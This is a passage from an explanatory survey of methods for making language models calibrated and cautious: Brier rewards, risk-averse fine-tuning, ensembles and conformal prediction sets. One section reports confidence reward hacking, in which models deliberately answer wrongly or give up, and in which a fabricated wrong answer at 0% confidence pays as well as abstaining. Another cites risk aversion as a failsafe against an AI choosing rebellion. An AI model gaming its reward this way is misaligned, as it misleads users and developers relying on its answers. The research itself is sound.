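The model rewarded only for whether its answers were right or wrong seems to have reported nearly full confidence in everything, since it was wrong 37% of the time and its calibration error was also 37 points. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Telling this model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the calibration error only to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 9 points even without such reasoning, so the reward accounted for most of the improvement.

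The improvement is much smaller on questions unlike those used in training, where the error was still 21 points. On maths problems, the model trained with the Brier reward and the separate classifier both had a calibration error of 10 points, but the classifier was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The Brier reward's advantage there is that it doesn't need a second large model running alongside the first, as the classifier does.

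Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a form of the Brier reward that gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Their model's calibration error fell from 38 points to 5, while its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the Brier reward by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

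According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), reinforcement learning is appropriate when a developer sees only the outcome of the action taken. For example, if a model sends a message to the wrong department, the developer learns that the choice was wrong but not which department was right. If the developer has the correct label, reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less noise.

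### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Small changes to the reward can make a model answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier penalty is the whole reward, an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. The researchers trained small models with different rewards to see when it happens. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed. The model earns more by giving up when its chance of being right is below the value in the last column.

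| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Giving up pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | never |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | never |
| Right or wrong, minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 50% |
| Right or wrong, minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

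As the theory predicts, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, because the model's chance of success on them is usually below the limit. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

That behaviour is a fault if the developer wants the model's best attempt at every question, but a hospital may want it. With the doubled penalty, the model earns more reward by giving up when its chance of success is below 50%, the same break-even point as in a test that deducts one point for an error. A developer who doesn't do this calculation risks setting an abstention threshold by accident. The model can also earn the same reward with a made-up wrong answer at 0% confidence as with "Unknown", and the made-up answer would mislead a user who overlooks the confidence.

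### Stakes hidden in the reward

The Brier reward is closely related to the break-even rule for abstaining. Suppose a model is given the same question in many tests at once, one for every confidence threshold t, each with the matching penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If it states a confidence of 70%, it answers in the tests with a threshold below 70% and abstains in the others. Tan and colleagues proved that, apart from a fixed bonus for being right, the rewards that never favour a wrong answer are exactly the weighted totals of such tests.

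The Brier reward gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so only 1% of the total weight is on thresholds above 90%. Training on it therefore teaches a model little about the cases where errors do the most harm. If an answer has a 91% chance of being right and the model reports 99% confidence, it loses only 0.006 on average. But 91% and 99% are the break-even points for penalties of 10 and 100, so the difference matters a great deal in medicine.

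An alternative reward gives every threshold equal weight. A right answer then earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). Claiming 99% instead of 91% now loses 0.118, about 18 times as much as under the Brier reward. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, this reward kept accuracy within about two points of the Brier reward's on three of four question sets. On the fourth, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy on the easiest group fell from 51% to 33%. The models had 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might not lose as much accuracy, but a reward that emphasises high stakes can be harder to train on.

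### Confidence in an answer is not knowledge of the odds

The average reward depends only on the average probability p, as with the losses that Bengs and colleagues studied, so a model trained this way should give 50% to "red" for both the known and the unknown urn. Damani and colleagues note that their setup does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

In one test for "uncertainty about uncertainty", the model assessed the same answer several times, and its stated confidence usually varied little. This variation measures how noisy the reports are, not second-order uncertainty, since a model that reported 50% every time for the unknown urn would show no variation.

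Training a model to give several answers does not solve this problem either, because the confidence in each answer is still a single number that could come from chance or ignorance. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give several answers with a confidence for each, such as 40% for tuberculosis, 30% for pneumonia and 30% for bronchitis. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. On a set of medical cases, three answers from one response included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer, and used about a third as many tokens. But the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55% to 43%.

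Guo and colleagues call a wrong answer epistemic if the model's confidence was above 50% and aleatoric otherwise. This differs from the usual sense, in which a wrong guess about the two rivers is an epistemic error even at 50% confidence. Under their definition, training reduced the epistemic share of errors from 92% to 35%. This result shows that the model made far fewer confident errors, but not that it was missing fewer facts.

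Their second method is closer to seeking information. They trained a model to write a marker while reasoning whenever a step seemed doubtful, and rewarded it as follows:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Adding a marker lowers the score by 1.5 if the answer is right and raises it by 2 if the answer is wrong, so it raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. A probe on the activations around the marker then decided whether to search for evidence. The system triggered a search for 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% before training, and 83% of its searches were for wrong answers. That precision is less impressive because the trained model got only about 29% of questions right on average across six question sets. If the test questions were similarly hard, a system that always searched would have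 a precision of about 71%.

This reward still scores a wrong guess about the rivers, which a search could have corrected, the same as a wrong guess about a coin toss. A developer could teach the model the difference by applying the idea of paired answers to stated confidence. The model would see one outcome, and the developer would score its prediction of a second. This requires questions with two independent outcomes.

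### Training agents to be cautious

Another line of work trains caution directly, because better confidence estimates don't make a model cautious. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this with small agents that chose between urns of ten marbles. Their work introduced the idea but isn't a current method for language models.

The starting point was meta-training, in which an agent with a memory practises on many tasks of the same kind, such as drawing from urns with different mixes of balls. The agent has to infer from what happens which task it faces. Training maximises the average reward over all the tasks. An agent that reaches the maximum behaves as if it updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chose the option with the highest expected payoff.

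Such an agent is neutral to risk because only the average reward counts, so it values a sure 0 the same as an even chance of winning or losing 1. It is also neutral to ambiguity. Given an urn with an unknown share of red balls, it averages over the possible shares, weighting each by how often it came up in training, and acts as if the resulting probability of red were known.

To make agents sensitive to risk, Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the outcomes that the agents experienced during training. Let T be the true probability of an outcome and V the value that the agent currently expects from it. The training program draws the outcome with a probability proportional to

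T × e^(βV)

If β is negative, the outcomes the agent values most come up less often than they should. Suppose an urn holds five green marbles worth 1 and five red ones worth −1, and β is −0.2. The program draws green only 40% of the time, so the agent learns that the urn pays about −0.2 on average and prefers a sure 0. An urn of ten green marbles still pays 1 every time, because the program has no worse marble to draw. For small β, the learned value is approximately the mean payoff plus β times its variance, which here is 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2.

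The trained agents behaved as intended across all 66 possible mixes of red, green and white marbles. With β = −1, they mostly chose the urn with the sure payoff of 0, and as β rose, they chose the risky urn more often. The same pattern held when the agents couldn't see the mix and had to learn it over 20 draws. But this method can't make an agent prefer the urn with known contents in Ellsberg's problem, since a single bet on either urn has the same mean and variance.

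For ambiguity, the researchers used an ensemble and a second stage of training:

1. They trained 20 agents separately on urns with red, white and green marbles.
2. They trained another agent, the meta-policy, on urns that could also contain blue marbles, which the ensemble had never seen. The meta-policy saw only the mean and standard deviation of the 20 agents' value estimates for each urn.
3. They tested the whole system on urns with yellow marbles, which were new to the ensemble and the meta-policy.

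Hiding the marbles from the meta-policy is the important step, because otherwise it might learn that blue is bad, which would not help it judge yellow marbles. Given only a summary of the estimates, it can learn that disagreement among them is bad, which also applies to yellow marbles.

The ensemble disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles rose. If blue marbles had a reward of −1 in training, the system avoided urns with many yellow marbles, and if blue marbles had a high reward, it sought those urns out. The researchers found the same effect in a small grid world where agents collected marbles. The cautious agent picked up fewer marbles of a new colour, and also slightly fewer of the good ones, because avoiding the new marbles got in its way.

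How the system handles unfamiliar cases therefore depends on how well such cases turned out in training. If a hospital trained such a system on cases where unusual patients mostly did well, the system would be bold with unusual patients.

The method detects unfamiliar inputs, not unknown odds. If all 20 agents had trained on urns with hidden mixes, they would all have learned the same best response, a 50% chance of red, and their agreement would not make the meta-policy more cautious. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about urns, patients and football teams, so few questions are entirely new to them. Ensembles of these models also disagree less as the models get larger.

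### Attempts with language models

*Soft Specialists* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten small sets of additional weights on one language model. The researchers had each member answer every prompt 12 times and measured how much the probability of refusal varied among members. This corresponds to the first stage of the urn experiment. The remaining stage, training a policy to respond to the disagreement, would produce the caution. The measurement is also noisy, because ten identical members that each refuse half the time would still show a variance of about 0.02 in their refusal rates from the 12 samples alone.

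Most related work on language models addresses risk. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) optimises the conditional value at risk, which is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose one model gives nine good responses worth 1 for every harmful one worth −5, and another always gives cautious responses worth 0.3. The first has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3. But if α is 10%, only the worst tenth of responses counts, and the cautious model scores higher, 0.3 against −5.

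The developer has to choose α before training, although a medical chatbot and a story-writing assistant need different amounts of caution. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input, so an operator can set it at the time of use. At sizes of up to 8 billion parameters, this model did about as well as separate models trained for each α. Passing α through the model's parameters was more reliable than writing it in the prompt, which fits the finding that models often fail to follow a confidence threshold stated in words.

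These methods guard against the model sampling a bad response by chance, but they identify bad responses with a reward model. If the reward model gives a high score to dangerous medical advice, the advice won't appear in the worst share at any α. The training therefore adds no protection when nobody knows how bad a response is.

Training on small gambles can also change choices about enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) want risk aversion to serve as a failsafe, because a risk-averse AI system with harmful goals would tend to prefer a safe arrangement with people to a risky rebellion. Developers can only offer small gambles in training, so the caution has to carry over to higher stakes. After training with the best methods, Qwen3-8B chose the safe "Cooperate" option in about 70% of cases with astronomical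 stakes, up from 2%. The researchers consider this too inconsistent for a failsafe. A system that takes the dangerous option 30% of the time would have about a 97% chance of taking it at least once in ten such choices, if the choices are independent.

### Choosing among a model's outputs

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change how a program chooses among the model's outputs. The simplest such program compares the model's stated confidence with the break-even point, and it greatly reduced losses in RiskEval. But many tasks involve more than answering or abstaining.

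Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, studied two of these. In the first, a model tutors a student who has made a mistake in maths, and the uncertainty is about which teaching strategy fits. In the second, a model drafts a review of a scientific paper, and the uncertainty is about the score that the paper deserves. (Their title uses "ambiguity" for cases in which people reasonably disagree, not for unknown odds.)

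Their main rule is Bayes-risk choice, which means expected utility applied to a list of candidate outputs. The model first writes many candidates. A classifier estimates the probability of each strategy, and another language model rates how good each candidate would be under each strategy. The program picks the candidate with the highest average rating, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives 50% to asking a question, 40% to giving a hint and 10% to a generic reply:

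| Candidate | Rating for "question" | Rating for "hint" | Rating for "generic" | Weighted average | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check the sign in your second step" | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| "Good try, have another look" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

Bayes-risk choice picks the specific reply. The worst-case rule picks the candidate whose lowest rating is highest, which here is the bland reply. It rejects the specific reply because of that reply's rating under a strategy that has only a 10% chance of being right.

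### Prediction sets and their guarantee

The worst-case rule is less extreme if it ignores the least plausible strategies. Conformal prediction is a principled way to decide which strategies to keep. It needs calibration cases with known labels that the classifier hasn't trained on. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so the score is high when that probability is low.

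Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the operator wants 95% coverage. The program takes the 95th lowest score as its cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the prediction set for a new case contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The set therefore contains the true label at least 95% of the time, however poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

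In the tutoring example, a cutoff of 0.85 keeps "question" and "hint". The worst ratings are then 4 for the specific reply and 3 for the bland one, so the worst-case rule also picks the specific reply. A cutoff of 0.92 includes every strategy with a probability of at least 8%, which brings back "generic", and the worst-case rule picks the bland reply again.

In the experiment, the classifier identified the strategy correctly only 47% of the time, so the prediction sets contained 77% of the possible strategies on average. Generic replies, or simply telling the student the solution, were in the set more than half the time. In the table of results, the reward is the score a separate model gives for teaching quality.

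| Rule | Reward | Beat a single sampled reply | Beat the human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sampled reply | 0.858 | – | 71.6% |
| Bayes-risk choice | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Bayes-risk choice within the prediction set | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.2% |
| Worst-case rule within the prediction set | 0.809 | 39.3% | 62.2% |

On peer review, the Bayes rule made the drafts more actionable for all three models and both collections of papers. The worst-case rule usually helped too, but by less, and it made one model's reviews less actionable on one of the collections. It did better on some other measures, such as whether a reader could verify the review's claims. Giving the program more candidates improved the Bayes rule's results but tended to worsen the worst-case rule's.

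Much of the Bayes rule's gain may have little to do with uncertainty. The rule chose the best of 32 tutoring replies or 64 reviews and was compared with a single sample, so picking the highest-rated candidate under almost any sensible rule would probably have helped. When Daheim and Gurevych replaced the review-score classifier with one based on the human reviews, the classifier's accuracy on one collection rose from 33% to 59%, but the quality of the chosen reviews didn't change significantly. Models, rather than students or authors, produced all the quality scores.

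The worst-case rule is harsher than the maxmin rule because it values a bet by the worst outcome in the prediction set, while maxmin uses the worst plausible odds. The prediction set is {red, black} for both of Ellsberg's urns, so it doesn't distinguish known odds from unknown ones. The worst outcome of a bet that pays $20 on red is therefore $0 for either urn, and a program that follows the rule values the two urns equally. The rule can make a system cautious but can't make it prefer known odds to unknown ones.

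### When the guarantee fails

The 95% is an average over cases like those in the calibration set, so it can fall when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a hospital calibrates a system on scans of which 10% are hard, and the system's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 99% of the easy scans and 59% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. At another hospital where half the scans are hard, the same system's coverage is 79%. Even at the first hospital, a doctor reading a hard scan can't rely on the 95%, because coverage for hard scans is only 59%.

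The peer-review experiment involved a change of this kind. Daheim and Gurevych trained their classifier on human-written reviews and then applied it to model-written ones, which may be one reason for its low accuracy. A confidence threshold calibrated on one set of questions can also work poorly on another, as Moon found when moving from common trivia to obscure subjects.

Cases with several right answers cause a different problem, because the standard method assumes that each case has one true label. Two good teachers may choose different strategies, and two good reviewers may give different scores. If the calibration data record only one of these answers, the guarantee covers the recorded label but not every acceptable one.

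One remedy is to collect several labels per case and use them all in the calibration. The guaranteed coverage then falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, where α is the permitted error rate (for example, from 95% to 90%). In practice, coverage often stays near the original target. Daheim and Gurevych used this method where they had several labels, but their tutoring data had only one per case. They recommend that future datasets include more.

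The guarantee covers only the label, so even if the right strategy is in the set 95% of the time, the reply the program chooses may still contain a mathematical error.

### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ most in what a developer or operator has to supply:

| Remedy | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | Control over training, and questions with checkable answers | Chance and ignorance look the same, and calibration is weaker on new kinds of question |
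| Training on the worst share of outcomes | Control over training, a reward model and a chosen share α | Mistakes by the reward model |
| Ensemble with a trained response | Several models, and unfamiliar cases whose outcomes are known | Unknown odds in cases that look familiar |
| Break-even threshold applied by a program | The cost of an error as a number, and calibrated confidence | Bad confidence estimates |
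| Bayes-risk choice | Probabilities for each possibility, and a rating of every candidate under each one | Errors in the probabilities and ratings |
| Conformal prediction set | Labelled cases that resemble future ones | Which option in the set to choose |
| Worst-case rule | A prediction set and the same ratings | Bland outputs when the set is wide |

Stakes are easier to quantify for a bet than for a missed cancer, so different settings favour different remedies. A hospital that can't put a number on a missed cancer can still ask for prediction sets that contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and let a doctor decide among the diagnoses in the set. An online shop that knows the cost of a wrong refund can use the threshold directly, without a prediction set.

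An operator who uses a model through a vendor's service usually can't retrain it, so they are left with decision rules applied outside the model. These rules add little computation when they only decide whether to answer. Bayes-risk choice needs more, since rating 64 reviews under five possible scores takes 320 ratings per paper. In the peer-review tests, restricting the sum to the prediction set cut the number of ratings by about a third to a half, with little loss of quality.

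The training remedies and the outside rules can be combined. A Brier reward improves the confidence that a threshold depends on, and calibration on local cases can correct some of the errors that remain for a particular hospital's patients. Neither step estimates how much more information would help, so the system needs a separate estimate of what is missing, such as the one the statistical tool gave the models in the biochemical searches, or one based on paired answers to the same question.
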